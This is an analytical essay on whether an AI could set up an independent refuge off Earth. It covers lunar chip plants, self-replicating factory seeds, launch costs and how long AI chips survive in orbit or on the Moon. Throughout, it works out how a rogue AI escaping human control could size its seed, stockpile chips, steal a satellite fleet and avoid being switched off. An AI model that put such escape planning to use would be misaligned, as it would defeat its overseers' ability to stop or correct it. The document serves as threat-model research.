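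Ellery's *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications* concludes that making solid-state computers from lunar resources would be impossible. It cites the lack of reagents, the controlled conditions and extreme temperatures the process requires, the cost of a chip plant, and the damage that lunar radiation and temperature swings would do to finished chips. The last reason is weak, because spacecraft have used transistors for decades. Cost might not deter an AI with a large industry and no shareholders. The lack of reagents and the need for controlled conditions are more serious problems, but they show only that a chip plant would be very difficult to build and run.

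### Vacuum tubes

Ellery's alternative is the vacuum tube, the glass device that the first electronic computers used where later ones used transistors. A tube needs only a few materials, such as tungsten for the filament, nickel for the electrodes and glass for the envelope. Ellery believes that about ten basic materials, plus imported salt, could provide all the functions of a robotic spacecraft. Tubes also withstand radiation well. One in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours, more than 26 years.

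Researchers have demonstrated some of the technology needed for a self-replicating factory. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Ellery reports that his group has 3D-printed electric motors. In *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (2025), he describes laboratory work that turned simulated lunar soil into aluminum wire for 3D printing. He has also steered a small robot around obstacles with a circuit of two artificial neurons. Nobody has combined such technologies into a machine that makes all its own parts, even on Earth with a supply of lunar materials.

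Using tubes instead of chips would sacrifice nearly all of the computing power. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, had about 17,500 tubes, weighed over 25 tonnes and drew 150 kilowatts. Even if each tube lasted as long as the one at the BBC, such a computer would lose one every 13 hours. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors. Replacing each transistor with a tube, at ENIAC's weight and power per tube, would take about 300 million tonnes of equipment and 1.8 terawatts, roughly half the world's average electricity output. The resulting machine would also run thousands of times more slowly than the chip.

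Because conventional computers made of vacuum tubes would be impractically large, Ellery proposes analog neural networks, in which the circuits themselves do the work of a program. He claims that the size of these networks grows only logarithmically with the difficulty of the task. The theorem he cites does not support this, because it reduces only the number of layers, and the number of neurons can grow slightly faster than the number of logic gates they replace. Analog circuits may be a good way to run a motor or guide a rover, but nothing in this work suggests that they could run an AI able to plan an escape from Earth.

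### Coarser chips and stockpiles

An off-Earth factory does not need to make chips as advanced as the best ones made on Earth. Metzger and colleagues imagine a lunar industry that starts with crude resistors and capacitors, then builds dust-free laboratories and simple lithography machines, and finally makes chips with fewer transistors than those from Earth. In their model, the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% to 95%, 99% and 100% over four generations of equipment. They set these percentages as targets rather than calculating them with the model.

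Coarser chips would provide much less computing power. Intel's 1993 Pentium, for example, had 3.1 million transistors, ran at 60 megahertz and used about 15 watts. By a crude comparison that counts only transistors and their speed, matching one Blackwell chip would take some 2 million Pentiums, which would use 30 megawatts to the Blackwell's one kilowatt or so.

An AI in a refuge would not need to think quickly. If it ran 10,000 times more slowly than today's AI, a thought that now takes a second would take almost three hours, but it could still plan next year's mining while simple controllers ran the machines. A model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each would fit on about 48,000 memory chips of early-1990s quality. Magnetic core memory, which Ellery proposes to combine with his tubes, would require 800 billion tiny magnetic rings, and a factory that threaded a thousand a second would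 need 25 years to make it. The most important capability for a refuge is therefore a chip plant of roughly 1990s quality. Such a plant would not need extreme ultraviolet light, but it would still need pure silicon, resins, dopants and clean rooms.

Until it had such a plant, an AI would do best to bring chips from Earth. If a packaged AI chip with its memory weighs 100 grams, a tonne contains 10,000 of them, equal by the same crude count to 20 billion Pentiums. With a stockpile, the AI would lose no computing power at first, but it would only postpone the need to make chips. How long it could wait depends partly on how well chips last in space.

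A stockpile of imported parts would also last longer if the base made its simpler electronics itself. Electronics make up 5% of the mass of Metzger's equipment. If a lunar plant could make the simplest nine tenths of those electronics, and all the other parts, only 0.5% of the equipment's mass would have to be imported. A 1,000-tonne base that replaced a tenth of its mass each year would then need half a tonne of advanced electronics annually, so a 10-tonne stockpile would last 20 years. In that time the AI would have to get its own chip plant working or learn to manage with slower computers.

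### What better AI engineering could change

Metzger and colleagues expect that after a few more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. This is an assumption about robots, not a finding about chip plants. Still, capable AI would certainly help. It could supply the knowledge now spread across thousands of specialized firms, run the plant without human workers, and redesign products to avoid scarce elements. It might also draw circuits with electron beams, a slow method that needs no masks and works in a vacuum.

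Even a very intelligent AI could not raise the concentration of tungsten in lunar soil or make crystals grow faster than physics allows. It would also have to build each generation of tools before using them to make the next. Suppose human engineers would need 20 years to establish a chip plant on the Moon, with 12 spent on design and troubleshooting and 8 on digging, processing and building. An AI that did the design and troubleshooting 100 times faster would still need a little over 8 years. More robots would shorten the physical work, but they would also need chips.

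Molecular manufacturing, which would build things atom by atom, might remove the obstacle altogether. Freitas and Merkle discuss a design by the engineer K. Eric Drexler for a molecular manipulator arm of about 4 million atoms. In theory, the arm could place its own mass in atoms in about four seconds, and the ratio between equipment and product would shrink from 35,000 to about 50. Nobody has built such an arm. With today's kinds of machinery, better AI would shorten the work of reaching full closure but would not eliminate it.

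Much of that work could happen on Earth. Metzger expects engineers to test each new piece of lunar equipment at sites that resemble the Moon before launching it, and a faction with its own company could do the same openly. A compact plant that made usable chips from simulated lunar soil, with no outside deliveries, would be much stronger evidence that a refuge was possible than any closure figure so far, and people could see it years before anything was launched.

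## How large the first shipment would have to be

A seed is the first shipment of equipment from which a self-reproducing industry would grow. Seeds in published designs for the Moon and the asteroids range from about 8 to 100 tonnes, though one design implies a seed closer to 1,000 tonnes. Most of the difference comes from how much help each designer expected Earth to keep sending.

The machines in every seed must collect power, dig soil, refine it into metals and chemicals, shape those into parts and assemble the parts into more machines. Computers must coordinate the work, and the robots need radio links to navigate. The table compares the lunar factory in the NASA summer study of 1980, which Freitas and Gilbreath edited, with the first set of equipment in the lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues modeled.

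| Job | NASA factory, tonnes | Metzger's first set, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 22 | 2.2 |
| Mining and paving | 16.4 | 0.4 |
| Refining and chemistry | 15.3 to 76.4 | 2.6 |
| Shaping parts | 0.1 to 20.4 | 2.0 |
| Assembly, storage and transport | 6.1 to 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Central computing and navigation | 3.2 | not listed separately |
| Total | 63 to 146 | 7.7 |

The NASA factory would use 1.7 megawatts and make about 11 kg of machinery per working hour. Metzger's set would use 64 kilowatts and make 4 kg of parts per hour. Metzger's set is so much lighter mainly because it cannot copy itself.

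### NASA's 100-tonne factory

The NASA team settled on 100 tonnes partly for convenience. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and Robert Frosch, a former head of NASA, had already used the figure in speeches. The team also chose it because some equipment is hard to make smaller. The smallest practical plant for dissolving lunar soil in hydrofluoric acid, for example, weighs about a tonne, and the design needs two slightly larger ones.

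After landing, five robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to pave a disk 120 meters across. Other robots would put up a roof of solar cells and install the chemical plants and then the workshops beneath it. Building each 100-tonne copy of the factory would take about 4,000 tonnes of soil. The team estimated that a complete description of the factory would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card today.

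Metzger gave this factory's closure as 80%, but the study itself describes a seed that makes "all of its own components." The team did suggest that importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper.

The team aimed for full closure but did not prove that the factory would reach it. A proof would require an inventory of every kind of screw, spring and circuit in the factory, which the team did not compile. Electronics is the weakest item. The study tentatively allots 3 tonnes to equipment for making electronics, but the listed items add up to its lower total of 63 tonnes only if those 3 tonnes are left out. One of today's most advanced chipmaking lithography machines weighs more than the whole seed.

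The factory would need one working year to unpack itself and another to make its first copy. A working year takes two calendar years, because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the two-week lunar night. If each factory builds its own copies, the number of working years needed to reach N factories is

T = 1 + log₂ N

If all the factories instead work together on one copy at a time, N factories finish the next one in 1/N of a year, and the total is

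T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

After ten working years, there would be 512 factories if each copied itself separately and 12,367 if they cooperated. The larger number is an upper limit, because reaching it would require thousands of factories to share the work of building one more without ever waiting for a part.

### Starting small

Metzger and colleagues wanted to land much less. Their first machines would use crude alloys to build a second generation, which would be 2.5 times as heavy as the first and less efficient. Later generations would add better metals, plastics and rubber, and each would need fewer imports than the last. People on Earth would operate the robots until the robots could work on their own. Landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years would yield 156 tonnes of industry and 60 humanoid robots. The yield would rise to as much as 40,000 tonnes if 41 tonnes were landed and the machines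 ran at full capacity.

These results depend heavily on how fast the machines work. A rough minimum for the time one generation needs to build the next is

time = mass to be made ÷ (output per hour × share of hours worked)

At 4 kg an hour, with sunlight 70% of the time, 7.7 tonnes of equipment would take about nine and a half months to make 2.5 times its own mass in new equipment. That assumes each printer lays down half a kilogram an hour. At 0.1 kg an hour, close to what commercial printers managed when the paper appeared, it would take almost four years. In the paper's model, reducing sunlight from 70% of the time to 40%, as at a site away from the poles, left the industry less than a tenth as large.

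Casting and rolling are much faster than printing. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) collects figures for ordinary factory machines. A plate-rolling machine processes its own weight in steel in two days, and a nut-making machine takes 10 to 26 days. Shubov estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole chain of shaping and assembly. Metzger and colleagues also expect to print molds and cast most parts in them. Shaping metal would therefore probably not limit a mature factory.

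Other designs also start small. Freitas and Merkle cite a design for a lunar factory that begins with 5 to 10 tonnes of equipment (two robots, a small furnace, molds, mirrors and solar panels) and grows under remote control. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it makes its first copy.

A smaller seed takes longer to grow. Going from 10 tonnes to 100 takes 3.3 doublings, or more than six years if each doubling takes two. A space agency may find the delay worthwhile, since a small seed is cheaper and engineers can fix problems as they arise. Metzger argues that getting a complete 100-tonne factory to work all at once would be overwhelming. The delay would be worse for a rogue AI, because people could cut off the supply of parts its machinery needed during those six years, so it would have reason to send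 the largest seed it could.

### Help from Earth

Shubov calls his factory "guided" because people run it, from Earth if it is on the Moon and on site if it is farther away. It makes simple parts and imports complicated machines. He gives no starting mass, but he expects several million tonnes of structures and machinery after 10 to 12 doublings, which implies a starting mass of around 1,000 tonnes or more. He doubts that anyone can build a fully independent version soon, and thinks one might come only after people have settled the solar system.

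At the other extreme, *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) proposes sending a single rocket with a little over 8 tonnes of cargo. It would carry a base station, four robots called spiders and several thousand circuit boards. The spiders would use the boards to build more spiders, and would also make simple mechanical tools like those common in the 18th and 19th centuries. In Jensen's simulation, 3,000 spiders turn an asteroid into the frame of a space station almost 5 km across in 12 years.

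Jensen describes this as near 100% closure, but his figure includes the supplies in the seed. Once the boards ran out, the spiders could not build more spiders or replace a failed processor. The design illustrates how much robots might build with a few tonnes of electronics if they could make everything else, but nobody has shown that they can.

| Design | Seed | Closure assumed | Doubling time | Human help | Left out |
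|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 100% | 2 calendar years, after 2 years of setup | none required | full parts list, detailed chip plant |
| Staged lunar industry | 12 to 41 tonnes in all | rises to 100% by the sixth generation | varies, with about 2 years per generation | remote operators until late in the process | cost of operators and of developing the technology |
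| Guided factory | not given, perhaps 1,000 tonnes or more | most parts, but not complex machines | not given, ideally under a year | remote operators or astronauts throughout | detailed design of the factory |
| Asteroid restructuring | a little over 8 tonnes | near 100%, counting the boards it brings | 15 months or less on average | very little after launch | making new circuit boards |

The doubling time in the last row is calculated from the growth from 4 spiders to 3,000 within 12 years. A 1980 workshop produced a still faster design. According to *Space Studies Institute Lunar Systems Workshop* (2017), it could make 95% of its own mass in 90 days, but the participants left out computers and the precision parts of machine tools. In general, the designs that look small or fast rely on Earth to supply the parts that are hardest to make.

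### What anyone has made so far

Nobody has built a self-reproducing factory, in space or on the ground. The NASA team proposed working toward one in four steps. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. The robot would then assemble other products, later make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from raw soil. Vontiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) laid out a 20-year program of development and demonstration.

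Engineers have managed the beginning of this program with very simple machines, but no machine has come close to the final step. In 2005, researchers at Cornell University showed a tower of four motorized cubes that built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, using cubes that people supplied.

The best demonstration on another world was MOXIE, a 17-kilogram NASA instrument that made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian air between 2021 and 2023. It made at most 12 grams an hour, about a thousandth of the rate at which the NASA factory would have to produce finished machinery. Nobody has done anything similar on the Moon or an asteroid.

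Researchers have tested ways to process lunar materials on Earth, mostly with imitation soil. Metzger and colleagues tested oxygen production plants on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010. Blue Origin melts imitation soil and uses an electric current to separate it into oxygen, iron, aluminum and silicon, and has made solar cells from the silicon. In 2025 it completed the detailed design of a system that would do this without human operators. The company says its silicon is over 99.999% pure, which is enough for solar cells, but chips need silicon with thousands of times fewer impurities.

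Also in 2025, a team led from the University of Potsdam made solar cells on glass melted from imitation lunar soil, though the layer that turns light into electricity was made from ordinary chemicals. That year Chinese researchers used real lunar soil from the Chang'e-5 mission to extract water and turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, in laboratory quantities. In early 2026, NASA reported a test in which concentrated sunlight drove the first stage of making oxygen from imitation soil.

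Asteroid material has received less attention. In 2016, the company Planetary Resources showed a small object that it had 3D-printed from a powdered iron meteorite. Microbes on the International Space Station have extracted metals from meteorite fragments, according to results published in 2026. The station also has a metal 3D printer, which made its first part in 2024, but it uses steel wire from Earth.

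All of this supports the chemistry in the seed designs, but it gives very little evidence about whether the machines could run for years in abrasive dust or whether their products would be good enough to build more machines.

### Launches and money

Landing one tonne near the Moon's poles requires putting about four tonnes into low Earth orbit, according to Metzger and colleagues. The table combines this ratio with Forethought's figures for launch costs, which are roughly $1,500 per kilogram today, $100 if each Starship flies about ten times, and $50 if it flies about 25 times. The last column assumes each Starship flight carries 150 tonnes. The table also applies the Moon ratio to the asteroid seed, and the 1,000-tonne row covers a heavy seed like the one Shubov's numbers imply.

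| Seed | Mass in low Earth orbit | At $1,500/kg | At $100/kg | At $50/kg | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tonnes | 32 tonnes | $48 million | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | 1 |
| 12 tonnes | 48 tonnes | $72 million | $4.8 million | $2.4 million | 1 |
| 41 tonnes | 164 tonnes | $246 million | $16 million | $8 million | 2 |
| 100 tonnes | 400 tonnes | $600 million | $40 million | $20 million | 3 |
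| 1,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes | $6 billion | $400 million | $200 million | 27 |

The four-to-one ratio is optimistic for Starship, which would have to land its hull as well as the cargo. If the ship weighs 100 tonnes empty, landing it with 100 tonnes of cargo takes about 800 tonnes of propellant in orbit. Launching the cargo and propellant would then take six flights rather than three and cost $90 million at $100 per kilogram. Leaving the ship on the Moon would add about $30 million, Forethought's estimate of the cost to build one.

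Neither of the cheaper scenarios has happened yet, because no Starship upper stage has flown twice. But Forethought estimates that reusing only the booster would cut the cost to about $228 per kilogram, or $91 million for the 400 tonnes that a 100-tonne seed requires.

Cheap launch weakens the case for a small seed. When Metzger and colleagues proposed theirs, a kilogram to orbit typically cost about $10,000, and launching a 100-tonne seed would have cost $4 billion. At $100 per kilogram, launching 100 tonnes would cost only about $35 million more than launching 12, and the larger seed would save several years of growth.

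The equipment would cost far more than the launches. Metzger estimated $17 billion to $60 billion for the staged industry by multiplying its mass in low Earth orbit by the cost of the International Space Station, about $360 million per tonne. That is too high in one respect, because most of that mass would be propellant. The same rate applied only to the 12 to 42 tonnes that land gives $4 billion to $15 billion. Shubov puts the whole colonization effort at $500 billion or more. None of these figures is a real cost estimate, because nobody has a working design to price.

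### What skilled AI labor would change

Capable AI would probably help most by reducing the cost of design and the need for human operators. Shubov thinks designing the shaping and assembly system alone might take hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work. AI systems that could do that work would remove much of the expense, and robots they controlled could replace the remote operators. Metzger warns that his group's model may be far too simple if no people are on site to repair broken machines. Robots could make those repairs too, if they were dexterous enough.

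Faster robots would also make the seed lighter. In the model, the 41 tonnes of imports fall to about 12 if the robots assemble equipment three times as fast, and rise to 83 if they work at a third of the speed.

But AI labor needs its own hardware. An advanced AI chip draws about a kilowatt, so 64 of them would double the power demand of Metzger's first set. The AI could avoid shipping the chips by staying on Earth and controlling the robots by radio, but then people could stop the factory by finding the AI's computers and switching them off.

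However intelligent the AI, energy would limit how fast its factory could copy itself. By the NASA study's figures, making each kilogram of new machinery takes about 150 kilowatt-hours. A factory that copied itself ten times as fast would need ten times the power, and at the study's weights its solar roof alone would grow from 22 tonnes to 220. Even if every other machine weighed nothing, the roof would take about five months, including nights, to collect enough energy to make another roof. An AI might well find lighter solar cells and more efficient processes that would shorten this time, but the factory would have to be able to make those cells itself.

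Nearly all that energy ends up as heat. To shed 1.7 megawatts at 60 °C, the NASA factory would need about 2,800 square meters of radiator, and more at lunar noon, when the surrounding ground is hotter than the radiator. An AI could not make poor ore richer either, but it could look for a better site.

Travel time would matter most when something broke, because a replacement part could reach the Moon within days of launch but might take months or years to reach an asteroid. An AI that expected people to cut off its supplies would have to pack its spares in the first shipment, so its seed would probably be heavier than these designs suggest.

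## How long computers last in space without repair

An outpost that cannot make chips can run only until its imported ones fail. Nobody has left AI chips in orbit long enough to learn how long they last, so estimates combine laboratory tests, a few short flights and records from data centers on the ground.

### What wears out

Radiation builds up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which makes the transistors leak current and eventually stop switching. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. A single particle can also flip a bit, which changes a stored number without damaging the hardware. The worst case is latch-up, in which a particle's trail of charge opens a path through the chip from the power supply to ground. The current surges and can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power quickly.

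Repeated heating and cooling slowly cracks a satellite's solder joints, because metal, plastic and silicon expand by different amounts as they warm. In most low orbits, a satellite cools and warms again each time it passes through the Earth's shadow, which happens about 16 times a day, or nearly 30,000 times in five years. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of these cycles.

The rest of the satellite may fail before the chips do. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon solar panels like Starlink's lose 8% of their output a year, which leaves 66% after five years and 19% after 20. Panels made of more expensive materials last much longer. Those on China's Gaofen-3 satellite lost about 1.4% in eight years. The systems that point a spacecraft cause roughly a fifth of spacecraft failures, and Starlink's thrusters are rated to last five years.

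Debris has been less of a problem so far. Forethought counts no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink flight, which suggests a yearly risk below about 1 in 9,000 per satellite. A stolen fleet would face a higher risk because it would have no collision warnings from Earth and would eventually run out of propellant to dodge debris.

A satellite without propellant stays up longer in a higher orbit, but it is closer to the inner Van Allen belt, where the Earth's magnetic field traps protons. The doses in the table are Forethought's figures for electronics behind 10 mm of aluminum. The thresholds come from Google's test of its Trillium AI chip. The chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, but the chip had no permanent failure by 15,000 rads. The times in the last column are rough because they depend on solar activity and the satellite's shape.

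| Altitude | Dose per year | Years to 2,000 rads | Years to 15,000 rads | Time before a dead satellite falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 50 rads | 40 | 300 | about a year |
| 550 km | 150 rads | 13 | 100 | up to about 5 years |
| 800 km | 1,000 to 2,000 rads | 1 to 2 | 7.5 to 15 | a century or more |

An AI that wanted its chips to last for decades would therefore find no good altitude in low Earth orbit, unless it could refuel its satellites to counter drag or shield them very heavily against radiation. Both problems occur within the range planned for Starmind, 500 to 1,002 km.

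A severe solar storm would flip many bits at once, degrade the solar panels and expand the atmosphere, making satellites lose altitude faster. Forethought expects one every 150 to 500 years, which means a 10% to 28% chance of at least one over 50 years.

### Google's proton beam

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes radiation tests of a Trillium chip and its host computer at a cyclotron in Davis, California. The researchers fired 67 MeV protons at the hardware while it ran memory tests, calculations and a complete AI model. They estimated that a shielded chip in orbit would receive 750 rads in five years, and the memory tolerated almost three times that dose. One chip received 15,000 rads, equivalent to a century in orbit at that rate, and its calculations were still correct.

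Brief errors were much more common than lasting damage. The chip gave a wrong result without warning about once per 17 rads, and memory errors that the built-in correction could not fix occurred about once per 44 rads. At 150 rads a year, each chip would have about nine silent errors and three or four uncorrectable memory errors annually. The host computer would crash about every 17 months.

Forethought estimates that a comparable chip would have 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors a year, at least 30 times fewer than Google's measurements imply. Even the higher rate would cause few problems for an AI that is running but not training, because it could reload its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from a clean copy. If the AI gave one answer per second, silent errors at the rate the Google team found would corrupt about one answer in three million.

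The beam test reveals little about aging, because at its highest intensity the beam delivers a century's dose in 15 minutes. The test also used only protons, whereas cosmic rays include heavier nuclei, which are more likely to cause latch-up.

An old chip may also keep running but give wrong answers. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-center chip and found that only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinities or other invalid values, which software can easily catch. The rest looked like ordinary numbers. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events involved a single bit, and standard memory correction can repair only one wrong bit in a block. It can detect two but not repair them. Radiation poses a similar problem for the stacked memory in AI chips, where one particle can upset a cluster of neighboring cells (*A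 Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, 2026).

The usual remedy is redundancy. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends correcting memory errors, running critical calculations twice, saving progress regularly and checking the final output. An AI could do all of this without human help, but running a calculation twice takes twice the computing, so a fleet would do less useful work than the same number of working chips could do without duplication.

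### Servers on the space station

Hewlett Packard Enterprise has tested ordinary servers in orbit for much longer than a beam test lasts. Its Spaceborne Computer-1 spent 657 days on the International Space Station between 2017 and 2019. *On the Edge of the Edge* (Smith, 2021) reports that two unmodified systems flew while two identical ones stayed on Earth for comparison. The software slowed, idled or switched off the computers whenever conditions left the normal range.

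The systems in orbit had more correctable errors than those on the ground, but they never gave a wrong answer and started normally after returning to Earth. HPE's Mark Fernandez (2023) reports in *Storage in Space Enables and Accelerates Edge of the Edge Computing* that all 53,936 completed experiments were successful.

Storage did much worse. Nine of the 20 solid-state disks failed, a rate of about 28% a year. HPE lost no data because it had redundant copies, but an AI that kept its weights on such disks would need many copies to last even ten years. With only 20 disks, the true failure rate is very uncertain, and newer disks may do better.

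Weightlessness caused another failure that ground tests would miss. HPE (2024) reported that loose wires floated into the cooling fans, which sanded them down and filled the case with dust. The engineers secured the wires in the next version. An AI sending its first outpost to an asteroid would probably encounter similar unexpected failures, and would have to fix them with whatever it had brought.

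The station was also an easy place for a computer to survive. Air carried heat away, astronauts could look after the machines, and the radiation dose in its low orbit was a third of that at 550 km. HPE now plans to test its Spaceborne Computer-4 on a lunar rover.

### Starcloud's chip

Starcloud-1, a 60 kg satellite launched in November 2025, carried an ordinary data-center chip into orbit outside a crewed station. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, its main purpose was to test whether an Nvidia H100 could work reliably in vacuum, under radiation and through repeated heating and cooling. Starcloud says the chip ran a version of Google's Gemini and trained a small language model.

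The analyst firm Futurum Group adds in *Will Starcloud’s Orbital Data Centers Solve NVIDIA’s Terrestrial Energy Crisis?* that the H100 caused no restart failures. A second Nvidia chip on the satellite, an A6000, failed during launch, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*. Starcloud's chief executive said Nvidia later invested in the company because of its flight data, but The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* reports that nobody outside the company has verified its claimed firsts.

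One surviving chip is very weak evidence about failure rates, because a chip with a 9% yearly risk of failure would last a year 91% of the time, and one with a 50% risk would still last a year half the time. Better evidence may come in 2027, when Starcloud plans to launch two 8-kilowatt satellites. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, which has 72 AI chips in each unit (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*), is due to launch the same year.

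### Failure rates on Earth

The best failure statistics on AI chips come from data centers on Earth. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days in a cluster of 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. A technician there can replace a failed part while the work continues from a saved copy. In orbit, the part stays broken, and the power and cooling installed for it go unused.

Forethought estimates a loss of 9% a year from Meta's experience. Counting all 419 failures would give about 17% a year, so the lower figure evidently includes only some of them. That may be reasonable, because not every hardware failure destroys a chip. Orbit has no dust or humidity, but it adds radiation, and launch vibration can break parts before they start work, so the real rate in orbit could be higher or lower than 9%.

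### Getting rid of heat

In a spacecraft, pipes carry the chips' heat to large panels, which radiate it away as infrared light. Forethought calculates how much a square meter of panel can shed:

net heat = 2εσT⁴ − heat absorbed from the Sun and Earth

Here ε measures how well the surface emits infrared (0.92 for a suitable white paint), σ is a physical constant, T is the panel's temperature above absolute zero, and the 2 is there because the panel has two faces. At 20 °C, the panel emits 770 watts and absorbs 137, a net loss of 633 watts. The net loss is 866 watts at 40 °C and 1,485 watts at 80 °C.

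Hotter radiator panels can be smaller, but AI chips slow down at around 85 °C, and the coolant must be cooler than the chips. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C. At 40 °C, a 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 115 square meters of panel, weighing about 280 kg with the plumbing.

The calculation's figure of 633 watts at 20 °C is slightly too high because it assumes that the paint absorbs only 9% of the Earth's infrared radiation. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, and correcting for this lowers the figure to about 585 watts. The correction does not change Forethought's conclusion that cooling is manageable.

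For an outpost without repair, leaks and aging matter more than the size of the radiator panels. If a pump stopped or a small meteoroid punctured a pipe, working chips could overheat. Sunlight also darkens the panels' white paint. If the paint went from absorbing 9% of sunlight to 30%, a 20 °C panel facing the Sun would shed only about half as much heat. The Google team prefers passive systems such as heat pipes, which have no pumps to fail. A satellite could also turn its panels edge-on to the Sun.

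### How long a fleet could keep one AI running

If 9% of the chips fail each year, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 0.91ᵗ

where N₀ is the starting number. About 62% remain after five years, 15% after 20 and 0.9% after 50. At a loss of 17% a year, the shares are 39%, 2% and 0.009%.

An AI could survive losing most of its hardware, because a single copy needs few chips. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, but if a strong one has 2 trillion parameters of 8 bits each, it takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so seven chips could hold the model, and 16 would leave ample room for its working data. The table shows how long a fleet would take to shrink to 16 chips if each satellite started with 72.

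| Satellites | Chips at the start | Years at 9% loss | Years at 17% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 720 | 40 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 72,000 | 89 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 72 million | 162 | 82 |

If 9% of the chips fail each year, making the fleet ten times larger extends its life by only 24 years. The decline of the solar panels would not necessarily shorten these times. Their output would fall by 8% a year, so there would be about enough power for the chips still working.

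The long times in the table are still unrealistic, because the last 16 chips of a large fleet would probably be on 16 different satellites, all of which would need working power, cooling and communication links. If each satellite had to run the model alone, only about one in a thousand would still have 16 working chips after 25 years, even at the lower loss rate. The formula also assumes that old chips fail no faster than new ones, which is doubtful over several decades.

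Below 600 km, the satellites would probably fall out of orbit before their computers failed. If the thrusters lasted their rated five years and the satellites then took up to five more to fall, the fleet would last about a decade. An AI might make its propellant last longer, but adding more chips would not keep the satellites in orbit.

### Spares, burial and cooler chips

An AI could make its chips last longer by leaving most of them switched off. Suppose an outpost has 72,000 chips. If it runs them all, it will have 7,200 working chips left after 24 years. If it runs only 7,200 and turns on a spare whenever one fails, it will use 648 spares a year, and its 64,800 spares will last a century. But spares can also fail in storage, and if 2% of them failed each year, they would run out after 55 years.

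The Moon would be a better place to keep computers than low Earth orbit, because it has no radiation belt. China's Chang'e-4 lander measured about 12 rads a year on the lunar surface while the Sun was quiet. At that rate it would take about 170 years to reach the 2,000 rads at which Google's memory began to malfunction, though solar storms would shorten that time. A few meters of soil would block most of the radiation. The soil would also keep the temperature near −20 °C, while the surface at the equator swings between about 120 °C and −130 °C.

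Buried chips would overheat, though, because soil insulates so well. With a temperature difference of 80 °C, a one-meter layer would let through less than a watt per square meter, so a single one-kilowatt chip would need more than 1,000 square meters to shed its heat. The outpost would have to run pipes to radiators on the surface, where they would be exposed to meteoroids and temperature swings. Burial on an asteroid would have the same problem. Switched-off spares produce no heat, so they could stay underground.

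Running chips slowly might help less than expected. HPE ran one of its systems on the space station as fast as possible and the other as slowly as possible, and both had about the same number of correctable errors. But slower chips run cooler, and a common rule of thumb is that electronics last about twice as long for every 10 °C drop in temperature. The rule applies to some kinds of chemical and electrical wear, but not to radiation damage or cracked solder.

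Manufacturers also make chips that resist radiation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that Starlink satellites already use some, but rules them out for affordable AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. An AI that cared more about survival than cost might choose them anyway.

### What old probes could run

The spacecraft that have lasted longest carry very modest computers. Voyager 1's computers have about 70 kilobytes of memory in total, and a compressed model with 100 billion parameters would need about 1.4 million times as much. Age has damaged even that small memory. In November 2023 a memory chip failed and the probe began sending gibberish. Engineers needed five months to find the fault and move the affected code elsewhere in memory. An AI on board might do this much faster, if the fault left its own reasoning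 intact.

A more useful comparison is NASA's Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012 and was still working more than a decade later. Its radiation-hardened processor runs at up to 200 megahertz and has 256 megabytes of working memory. About 400 such computers could hold the 100-billion-parameter model. If each performed one multiplication per clock cycle, they would take a little over a second to produce each word, or probably several seconds including the time to pass data between them. Nobody has tried this, and a stronger model would need more machines, but an AI could last much longer by running on slow computers like these.

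### Robotic repair

The Google team says it is impracticable for technicians to replace failed chips in space, and Forethought expects no such maintenance for the foreseeable future. Robots have done simpler jobs in orbit than opening a damaged computer and replacing a chip. In 2007, an American military experiment called Orbital Express used a robotic arm to move a battery and a flight computer between two satellites designed for the purpose. In 2020, Northrop Grumman's MEV-1 spacecraft docked with a communications satellite that was low on propellant and then steered it for five years.

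Robots that could move parts between satellites would let an AI combine the working parts of broken ones. Suppose a satellite needs five systems (chips, power, cooling, pointing and communications), and each has an even chance of lasting 20 years. Without repair, about 3% of satellites would still have all five working after 20 years. Robots that could move any part to any satellite could raise that share to nearly 50%.

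That is an upper limit, because moving between satellites in different orbits can take a lot of fuel, and the robots would wear out too. Repair would be easier at a single base on the Moon, where a robot could carry a part from one rack to the next. Even there, the stock of working chips would keep shrinking until the base could make new ones.

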